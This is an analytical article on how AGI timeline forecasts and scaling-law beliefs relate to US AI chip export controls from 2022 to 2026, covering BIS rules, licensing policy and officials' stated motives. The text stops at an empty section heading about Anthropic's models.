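# AGI Timeline Claims in National Security and Export Control Policy

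## What do AGI timelines and chip export controls mean?

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work. An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. It issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022, mainly targeting China, and summarised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

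AGI forecasts come mostly from AI researchers and a few small institutes, while trade lawyers and officials work on export controls. An argument connecting the two subjects goes roughly as follows. AGI may be only a few years away. The country that builds it first may gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. Building AGI takes enormous numbers of chips, and the United States and its allies control the hardest steps in making them. The United States should therefore keep those chips from China while it can. People who accept one step of this argument often reject the next, and people can also support chip controls for other reasons.

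### What the forecasts are about

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including memory and reasoning, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from a Google DeepMind group, describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. This is stricter than RAND's definition, because a system could do most paid work and still lack some of those capabilities.

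Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used the label "Super Intelligence" (SI) to mean AI of any kind. BIS switched to this label in a footnote to its chip rule of that November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

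Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to build better AI, and "full RSI" means that models build their successors without human work. The podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) describes the usual scenario for runaway improvement. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, supposes that a company with about 200 researchers builds one AI that is very good at research. The company could then run 100,000 copies in parallel, each working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. The copies would improve the next model, which would be even better at research. Even this scenario depends on hardware, because the copies need chips to run on.

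AGI forecasts can differ by decades depending on which event they predict. Suppose an AI researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. As Sarma and colleagues point out, both may be right. The researcher means the first system with the capability, perhaps running inside a single company, while the economist means the point at which it affects the labour market. They could agree on every test score and still give different dates. History offers little guidance on how long the gap between the two events will last. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

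Forecasts can also differ widely within a single survey. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap is time for adoption, and part is probably wording, since a change of framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, according to Sarma and colleagues.

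More evidence will not necessarily close such gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim passed under the one based on task performance and failed under three others. It was undecided under the economic family because there was not enough evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are tentative and some may be out of date, but it is hard to dispute that the answer depends on the definition. Definitions also affect policy recommendations. In 2024 wargames that Sarma and colleagues cite, players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

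### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Suppose a forecaster puts a 10% chance on AGI arriving within two years and a 50% chance on its arriving within six. That leaves 40% for the four years in between and 50% for later or never. A newspaper would probably report this as "AGI in six years", though the forecaster thinks it just as likely that AGI won't have arrived by then. Arrival within two years is unlikely on this forecast, but a 10% chance is still large for a risk. If two years pass with no AGI and no other news, the chance of arrival in the next four years rises from 40% to about 44%, because the first 10% has been ruled out and 40 is about 44% of the remaining 90.

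Real forecasts have the same form. Aguilera Briones reports that the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so even a group with a distant median saw some chance of early arrival. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit under 30%, up from around 15%. Its author calls the guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

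Short timelines are forecasts that put AGI or transformative AI within a few years of the forecast date. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes forecasts of this kind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts a harder target, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world with no AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think this is likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.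 The revision relied heavily on one estimate by the evaluator METR, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Neither target is AGI as defined above, so quoting either date as an AGI date misstates the forecast.

### Why chips became the point of control

Researchers have found that AI models improve at fairly predictable rates as model size, training data and computing power (compute) grow. These patterns are called scaling laws. Many leaders of the big AI companies expect them to continue to hold. If they do, superintelligence could come in three to five years, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations, though he adds that other researchers are more sceptical. Continued scaling would also require a huge number of chips. Barath Harithas of the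 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and that by 2030 a single leading model could take millions.

Compute is also the ingredient of AI that governments can most easily control. Data, algorithms and finished models are information that anyone with a copy can copy again, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why this matters: large clusters draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, sellers can refuse to supply chips, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and a few firms dominate key steps in making them. But compute alone is not sufficient for good AI. A country with fewer chips can get further with better algorithms, or may waste the chips it has.

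The chip supply chain starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The most advanced, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which can draw finer features. The EUV business is hard to enter because less than 1% of the energy from the light source reaches the wafer, and the machines initially cost more than $100 million each. A chip factory, or foundry, uses lithography and many other tools to make processors that another company, such as Nvidia, has designed with specialised software. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging firm joins the memory and processor into a finished AI chip, and an operator installs thousands of these chips in a data centre. The last step is remote access, which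 lets customers anywhere in the world rent time on the chips.

Some of these choke points are harder to get around than others. In 2022 the Chinese foundry SMIC used the older DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which experts had thought it couldn't do. It split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures and laid them over one another.

The usual measure of the controls' effect is the compute gap, the ratio of the compute available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and about 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, or roughly three to one. That count leaves out smuggled chips and does not adjust for differences in chip speed. The gap was wider when measured by the performance of chip clusters. Segal gives the United States about 75% of the world total in May 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Harithas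 of CSIS doubts that national totals matter much. He argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up, and he thought it could already match the largest US training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips.

### How a US export licence works

BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each category a number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and 4A090 for computers that contain such chips. Anyone who wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination or buyer must apply for a licence, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can make an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh each application without presuming denial. Much of the politics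 of chip controls is about which of these two policies applies to items already on the list.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000. TPP combines how many operations the chip can do each second with the length of the numbers it works on. Exporters still need a licence, and to get one they must now certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS expected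 about 100 more applications a year, because firms apply more often when refusal is not the default.

US rules also apply to goods that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US jurisdiction because its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as makers of advanced chips generally do. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips. Foundries must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has US approval or the foundry can show otherwise. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even at an office in a third country, according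 to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Renting chips was harder to fit into a system built around shipments. In November 2026 BIS announced that it was bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical exports (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million TPP in total, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP each. The rule still regulates the transfer of a chip or a change in its use, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence at that point. BIS reviews these applications case by case and exempts the commercial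 recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run.

### How a forecast enters a policy

A forecast can be the stated reason for a policy, when officials cite the expected arrival of AGI in a rule or speech as grounds for acting. It can be a private motive, when officials act because they believe AGI is near but write down other reasons. Or it can be a later justification, when officials adopt the policy on other grounds and its defenders cite the forecast afterwards.

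Stated reasons, private motives and later justifications each need different evidence. Stated reasons can be found in the policy documents. In its November 2026 rule, for example, BIS justifies the new limits by the danger that advanced models could help rivals with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Those harms do not require AGI, and BIS attaches no date to them. Private motives are harder to establish, because the evidence is mostly what officials said in interviews and memoirs, often years later, and someone who acted for several reasons may best remember the one that now looks far-sighted. The main evidence that a justification came later is the order of events. The opinions of outside analysts are weaker evidence than any of these. Harithas, for example, writes in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that export controls are about AI "and specifically" the most compute-hungry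 systems, and that planners expect the first country to reach AGI to dominate for a century, but he names no planner who thought so.

A policy depends on a forecast if someone who rejected the forecast, but agreed on everything else, should reject the policy. A forecast may have persuaded officials to adopt a policy that doesn't depend on it, and officials may also have written a rule that never mentions AGI but makes little sense unless AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish "timeline-contingent" strategies from investments that are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. They put strict near-term safety requirements in the first group and government expertise in testing AI systems in the second.

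To apply the test, one states the policy, its purpose and the forecast, then changes only the forecast. If a chip ban is meant to keep China's military from using today's AI to plan cyberattacks, someone who expects AGI in fifty years has as much reason to support it as someone who expects it in five. Now suppose that the ban's only purpose is to reach AGI first, and that it will hold China back for six years, until China's own chip industry catches up. The made-up forecaster above sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives within those six years, while a doubter sees a 5% chance. The ban's expected benefit is therefore a tenth as large for the doubter, but its drawbacks, lost sales and a faster Chinese chip programme, are the same for both. If those drawbacks outweigh the benefit the doubter expects but not the benefit the forecaster expects, the forecaster should support the ban and the doubter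 should oppose it, so the case for the ban depends on the forecast.

Two things complicate the test. First, "rejecting the forecast" needs a definite meaning. A person who rejects a 50% chance of AGI within six years may still accept a 5% chance, and governments routinely prepare for unlikely events when the stakes are high enough. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI planning with planning for a war over Taiwan. Second, beliefs about timelines are often tied to beliefs about the value of compute. Many people who expect AGI late do so because they think scaling will stall, and if it stalls, an extra million chips is worth less for any purpose that relies on ever-larger models. The test therefore has to vary the expected date and the value of compute separately.

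## Did the 2022 chip controls rest on a forecast of AGI?

The officials who designed the October 2022 chip controls acted on a forecast that AI models would keep improving as developers used more compute. There is little evidence that they acted on a forecast of AGI, and a person can expect models to keep improving without believing that AGI is near.

The Biden administration decided on the controls before most people outside the field had given AGI much thought. President Biden's staff spent his first two years in office preparing them, and he had signed off by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). BIS published the rule in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, people inside the AI labs believed in scaling laws but many outside did not, as a speaker notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip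 Bans Aren't Working*. The excitement that followed ChatGPT therefore can't explain the controls, but an earlier belief in AGI could, because some AI researchers already expected it soon.

### How a scaling forecast differs from an AGI forecast

In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a paper that fitted a curve to the errors language models make when they predict text. On that curve, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11%. A scaling forecast assumes that the curve will continue. A forecast of when AGI will arrive must also assume how fast developers will add compute and how small the error must become before a model can do nearly all intellectual work. The political scientist Henry Farrell similarly treats the bet on scaling and the bet on AGI as separate beliefs in *America’s Plan to Control Global AI*, published in Programmable Mutter.

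A forecast that models will keep improving with more compute can support chip controls by itself, whereas an AGI forecast supports them only if AGI needs a lot of compute. An official who expects this improvement but doesn't expect AGI before 2060 still has a reason to keep chips from a rival's army, because she thinks that whoever has more chips will have better models for finding targets or breaking into networks. A colleague who expects AGI in three years, but thinks it will come from a new algorithm that runs on modest hardware, has little reason to restrict chips.

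Because the two beliefs tend to go together, evidence that an official held the first is easily mistaken for evidence of the second.

### The reasons BIS published

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls mostly by what China was already doing. BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using them to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. Some of these worries were much older than the scaling-law paper. In 2015 BIS had restricted exports to four Chinese organisations involved with supercomputers that it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work.

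In its reasons for the controls, BIS noted China's announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is a Chinese goal and not a prediction of what AI will be able to do by then. The American forecast it quoted was an intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rule and wrote much more about AI models. It was now worried that "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, could help China design and use weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. It listed other military uses, from unmanned combat systems to cyberattacks. BIS had learned that some chips the 2022 rule didn't restrict were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it did restrict. It therefore added a limit on performance density, so that buyers couldn't get the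 same computing power by combining many smaller chips.

One commenter objected that China's military systems mostly run on older chips, which the controls would barely affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips. The reply doesn't rely on any future AI system.

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published that December, placed controls on high-bandwidth memory. BIS argued that such memory was necessary for advanced AI models, which could serve armies and intelligence agencies, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, a danger it had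 not named in 2022. The date in this explanation is 2049, the year by which China's leaders want a world-class military.

BIS doesn't mention AGI in its stated reasons for any of the three rules, and it gives no date by which it expects AI to reach a particular level. These omissions are weaker evidence of its motives than they may seem, because an official whose real worry was AGI would have had to write much the same text. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS is supposed to control items that could aid threatening military programmes, spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine US foreign policy, including on human rights, and the harms cited in the three rules closely match that list.

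Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, says in the interview *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* that he finds nothing in the 2022 rule to indicate a purely economic motive. The overt reason, he says, is that a country needs advanced computing over time to modernise its military. But he thinks the connection between the controlled item and the harm is looser than in traditional export controls, which usually covered items with an identified use in a weapon. An AI chip has thousands of uses, most of them civilian. Keeping all such chips from a whole country is justified only if one expects general computing power to turn into military power, and a scaling forecast is one reason to expect that.

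The technical limits also suggest that AI was a target in its own right. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the 2022 rule combined a chip's processing power with the speed of its connections to other chips, on the assumption that raw parallel processing drives AI capabilities. Fast connections matter when many chips work on one job, as in training a large model. They also matter for nuclear simulations, so the limit on connection speed does little by itself to show that AI was a separate target.

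The way BIS measured processing power is better evidence that it was concerned with more than weapons simulations. It set a limit of 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP that, like TPP, depended on the length of the numbers a chip works on. By Nvidia's published specifications, the A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scores about 4,990 on the 16-bit arithmetic common in neural networks but only about 1,250 on the 64-bit arithmetic common in physics simulations. If BIS had cared only about weapons simulations, a 64-bit measure would have been the natural choice. It used one elsewhere in the same rule, as part of its definition of a supercomputer.

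### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before BIS published the 2022 rule, Biden's national security adviser explained the thinking behind it. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

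Under a sliding scale, the best chip China may buy improves whenever American firms release a better one, so the gap stays about the same, whereas under a fixed limit it grows. If each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, a buyer two generations behind has chips a quarter as fast as the best. If the limit stays fixed for three more generations, the buyer's chips will be a thirty-second as fast, unless it finds another supplier or learns to make better ones itself.

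Sullivan didn't mention AGI. He expected a few technologies to matter greatly "over the coming decade", and ranked biotechnology and clean energy equally with computing, in which he included AI, microelectronics and quantum information systems. He described an unnamed competitor as determined to overtake the United States in technology. He also said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and in time weaken them on the battlefield, an argument that would apply even to a country with no AI industry.

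BIS returned to the speech in 2023, when a commenter quoted it. BIS replied that the 2022 controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy and resulted from "the speed of the technological advancements" that could serve the most sensitive security purposes. That reply is about as close as BIS comes to a forecast in explaining the 2022 rule, and it addresses how fast technology is moving without predicting where it will end up.

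The speech's goal of a very large lead makes sense to someone who expects AGI soon, but also to someone who only thinks that each new generation of chips makes AI noticeably better.

### What the officials remember

Ben Buchanan, who later became the White House special adviser on AI, gives one of the fullest accounts of how the idea began in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025. He calls the 2020 scaling-law paper probably the strongest technical signal. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 followed that May and showed that large investments in compute could produce more capable models. He says this was enough to convince him and others about to join the administration that computing power was important. He names Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins as the rest of a small group that arrived in 2021 with that belief and spent two years getting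 the government to act.

Asked about AGI, Buchanan says that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He says the group had justified them by the chips' use in nuclear weapons work, code-breaking and other areas "before even considering really powerful AI systems". His answer explains how one can defend the policy, but it doesn't settle whether those other reasons suffice or what he and his colleagues privately expected in 2021.

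This testimony calls for caution. By late 2025 the bet on compute had succeeded spectacularly, and it is easy to remember having been right. Buchanan is also defending a policy he helped make, which would be easier to attack if it had rested on speculation about AGI. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic (ChinaTalk, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*), which has lobbied for strict chip controls. On compute, though, there is evidence that hindsight can't have shaped. In the summer of 2020, before he joined the White House, Buchanan published an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that the United States should shift its focus from data to computing power.

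The historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, gives an account similar to Buchanan's from outside the government. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes his view that "the real cause" of the policy was that officials at the National Security Council expected better chips to make AI more capable. Concern over scaling laws then led the administration to target China's access to AI chips. Miller's *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven’t) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes the aims as slowing China's chip industry and keeping the US lead in the computing that underlies AI. He may have relied on some of the same people as Buchanan, so it is hard to say how much his account adds.

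According to a Brookings article, the focus on superintelligence came later, after ChatGPT, and led to the 2023 update and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That order of events is plausible, but the article cites no document or official to show that this focus led to the 2023 update, and BIS gave no such reason at the time.

Analysts writing soon after the rule also thought it was aimed at AI. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, explained that BIS had restricted graphics processors because of their role in deep learning. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, called the rule a "massive policy shift". A forum post from the time, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, highlights Allen's conclusion that the Biden administration "believes the hype" about AI's transformative potential. Allen inferred this belief from the policy, and someone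 can believe that AI will be transformative without predicting when.

The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had a "second agenda", arms control, which is closer to the fears that people associate with AGI. If the Chinese military couldn't get the chips, it might be slower to develop AI-driven weapons, which would leave time to agree on rules for them. The article lists "computers that lock out their human creators" among the eventual dangers. It appeared seven months after the rule, so it is less likely to reflect hindsight than the later interviews. But the plan it describes is mainly about missiles, sensors and cyberweapons, and the article gives no date for the more distant danger.

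### The case that AGI was the motive

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, disagrees with Buchanan's version. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces the controls to two ideas. The first was "compute governance", the view, popular among AI safety researchers, that restricting hardware is a way to control AI. The second was Washington's growing interest in technological choke points. He says that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about the misuse of AI became a worry that China might misuse it and, if it reached AGI first, gain a strategic advantage. The October 2022 controls followed. Triolo goes further in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), where he writes that the "deeper argument" US officials make is about a race to superintelligence, which would give the winner a decisive advantage in five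 to ten years.

Much of Triolo's evidence concerns who knew whom. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, drove the policy from the White House and the Commerce Department and strongly influenced Sullivan. One of CSET's main funders was Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was also an early backer of Anthropic. It is reasonable to think that ideas about AGI spread through these connections, but a shared funder doesn't show when any particular official expected AGI to arrive. Triolo is also a longstanding critic of the controls, and a speculative motive suits his argument that they have done far more harm than good.

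Timing is also a problem for Triolo's account. His clearest examples of AGI thinking come from after the decision, such as an essay on democracies and AI that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in late 2024. Writing in 2026, Triolo uses the present tense for his "deeper argument", describing it as one that officials "make". The part of his history that does fit 2021 and 2022 is compute governance, which is a belief about what chips do for AI, and he and Buchanan largely agree on it.

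Sullivan's recollections partly support Triolo. In mid-2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that transformative AI within the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility", though not certain even by 2030. He had taken that possibility very seriously as national security adviser, and AI demonstrations had impressed him from early in his tenure. He also thinks that denying China high-end compute helps the United States win the race to powerful AI. But he held the job until January 2025, and he doesn't say that he was already planning around AGI when he approved the 2022 controls. He says the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input that it could use against the United States. Language models then affected how the administration thought about national security advantage and what to restrict.

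The gaps in the 2022 controls are also weak evidence against an AGI motive. Buchanan, who calls his own view "maximalist", would have liked to restrict high-bandwidth memory sooner; those controls came only in December 2024. He also thinks a more aggressive option was to block chipmaking equipment through the foreign direct product rule instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. If the whole administration had expected AGI within a few years, and expected compute to determine who got it, it would have had strong reason to close such gaps at once. But governments often move slowly on things they consider urgent, and Sullivan had allies and other interests to weigh.

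There is good evidence that the controls rested on the scaling forecast. Buchanan had argued in print for the importance of compute before he took office, the 2022 limits suit AI training, and Miller's and Triolo's accounts both include the forecast despite their different views of the policy. No comparable evidence from 2021 or 2022 has so far emerged for the AGI forecast. Some members of the group may well have thought AGI possible within a decade, and even a small probability could have made them push harder. The memos they wrote while preparing the controls would be the best evidence of this, but Buchanan, Sullivan and Triolo quote none.

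## What part did forecasts play in the rule changes of 2025 and 2026?

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government tightened its AI export rules, loosened them and tightened them again. A belief that very powerful AI was close probably influenced the first change, the AI Diffusion Rule. For the later changes, the best-supported motives are trade talks, revenue and the discovery that restricted chips were reaching China. The official who made the clearest public statement about timelines thought that predictions of a fast takeoff had failed, and favoured selling more chips.

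### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with broad exceptions for companies from 18 close allies. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained cut off. Most other countries, including Switzerland and India, would each have had a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Approved data-centre operators could have exceeded the quota.

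The rule would also have controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to most countries if the weights were private and training had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

The Biden White House justified the rule by citing the same dangers, from weapons of mass destruction to mass surveillance, that BIS had cited a month earlier when it restricted high-bandwidth memory. The rule's design is better evidence of what officials expected. They would have had little reason to ration the world's compute until the end of 2027 unless they thought its location in those years would matter a great deal. They also based the threshold for controlling model weights on training compute, which they treated as a guide to how dangerous a model could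 be. Both choices rely on a scaling forecast, but that forecast need not include AGI.

The evidence for an AGI forecast comes from the officials themselves. Sullivan later recalled taking the possibility of transformative AI very seriously while in office. Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years, quite likely during President Trump's term, although he disliked the label AGI. He had left the White House less than two months earlier, so hindsight is a smaller problem here than in his memories of 2021. Senior officials therefore expected very powerful AI soon when their administration approved the rule, but nobody has yet shown the same for the 2022 controls. Neither man has said that the rule depended on this expectation.

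A day later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a narrower rule about chip factories, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS said it was responding to public requests for clearer procedures and wanted to help foundries and packaging firms comply. The previous autumn, analysts had found parts made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a company that US rules barred from using TSMC. BIS therefore had a recent evasion to deal with and did not need a forecast to justify the rule.

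The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not dispute the Biden administration's view of how fast AI was advancing. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested, and that BIS promised a replacement without settling what it would be. The rule had also put some older BIS guidance into law, so companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The rule remained on the books, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

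### The H20 and the trade talks

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within the limits BIS set in 2023. The chip is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which makes it better at running trained models than at training new ones. Reasoning models use a lot of compute while they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, and the leaders of the House committee on China asked the administration to consider restricting the H20.

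On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. The government did not publish a rule, so its stated reason is known mainly from what Nvidia told investors. The government was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The government reversed its decision within about three months. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted that spring. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 a "negotiating chip" used in talks with China. Lutnick also gave a commercial reason: Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy Nvidia's fourth-best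 chip. In August Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Forecasts about AI can't explain that payment, because it doesn't change how useful the chips are to Chinese laboratories.

Trade talks also affected controls on other goods. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. China announced much wider controls on rare earths the next month. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October, both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

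One official did speak publicly about the pace of AI. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. They had predicted a rapid takeoff to AGI, with the leading model improving itself and leaving the others behind, but he said the leading models were clustering around similar scores. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear that a modest number of extra chips will decide a race. Sacks supported the H20 sales, but he wrote the post a month after the government had promised the licences and didn't offer it as an explanation for them. The post is better evidence of White House thinking before its next decision, on a much stronger chip.

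### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25%. He said he had already told Xi. He promised conditions that would protect national security, and otherwise talked about jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to published specifications, the H200 has six to seven times the TPP of the H20, so this was a far larger concession than the one in July.

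The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 by moving such chips to case-by-case review. Its brief explanation was that the change was necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It didn't forecast what AI would be able to do or when, or explain why it had considered the same sales too dangerous a day earlier.

The conditions better indicate BIS's aim, which was to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. This is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", because even a small lead would satisfy it. An official who expected AGI within a few years, and expected compute to determine who built it, would have had good reason to insist on the larger lead.

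The best-known condition caps shipments to China and Macau at 50% of US volume, and BIS applies it to each product separately. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to customers for use in the United States, it may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. If Nvidia and AMD each sell a qualifying chip, each has its own allowance, so the cap limits China's share of each type of chip but not its total compute. A chip made only for China, with no US volume, would have no allowance. It would also fail the requirement that the product already be on sale in the United States, so on a plain reading the H20, which was made for China, cannot qualify for the new review.

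Two features of the rule are hard to explain as ways of slowing Chinese AI. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review if it wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but it faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for one in Singapore, which American officials could probably inspect more easily. The easier review also applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments to China from any other country keep the presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, most of them have to enter the United States before they can go to China.

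This detour allows an independent American laboratory to test the chips, which is BIS's stated purpose. It also allows the government to collect its 25%. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, so an import tariff was legally safer than the 15% arrangement for the H20. It is hard to say whether testing or revenue mattered more to the people who designed the detour.

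### A letter about Anthropic's models

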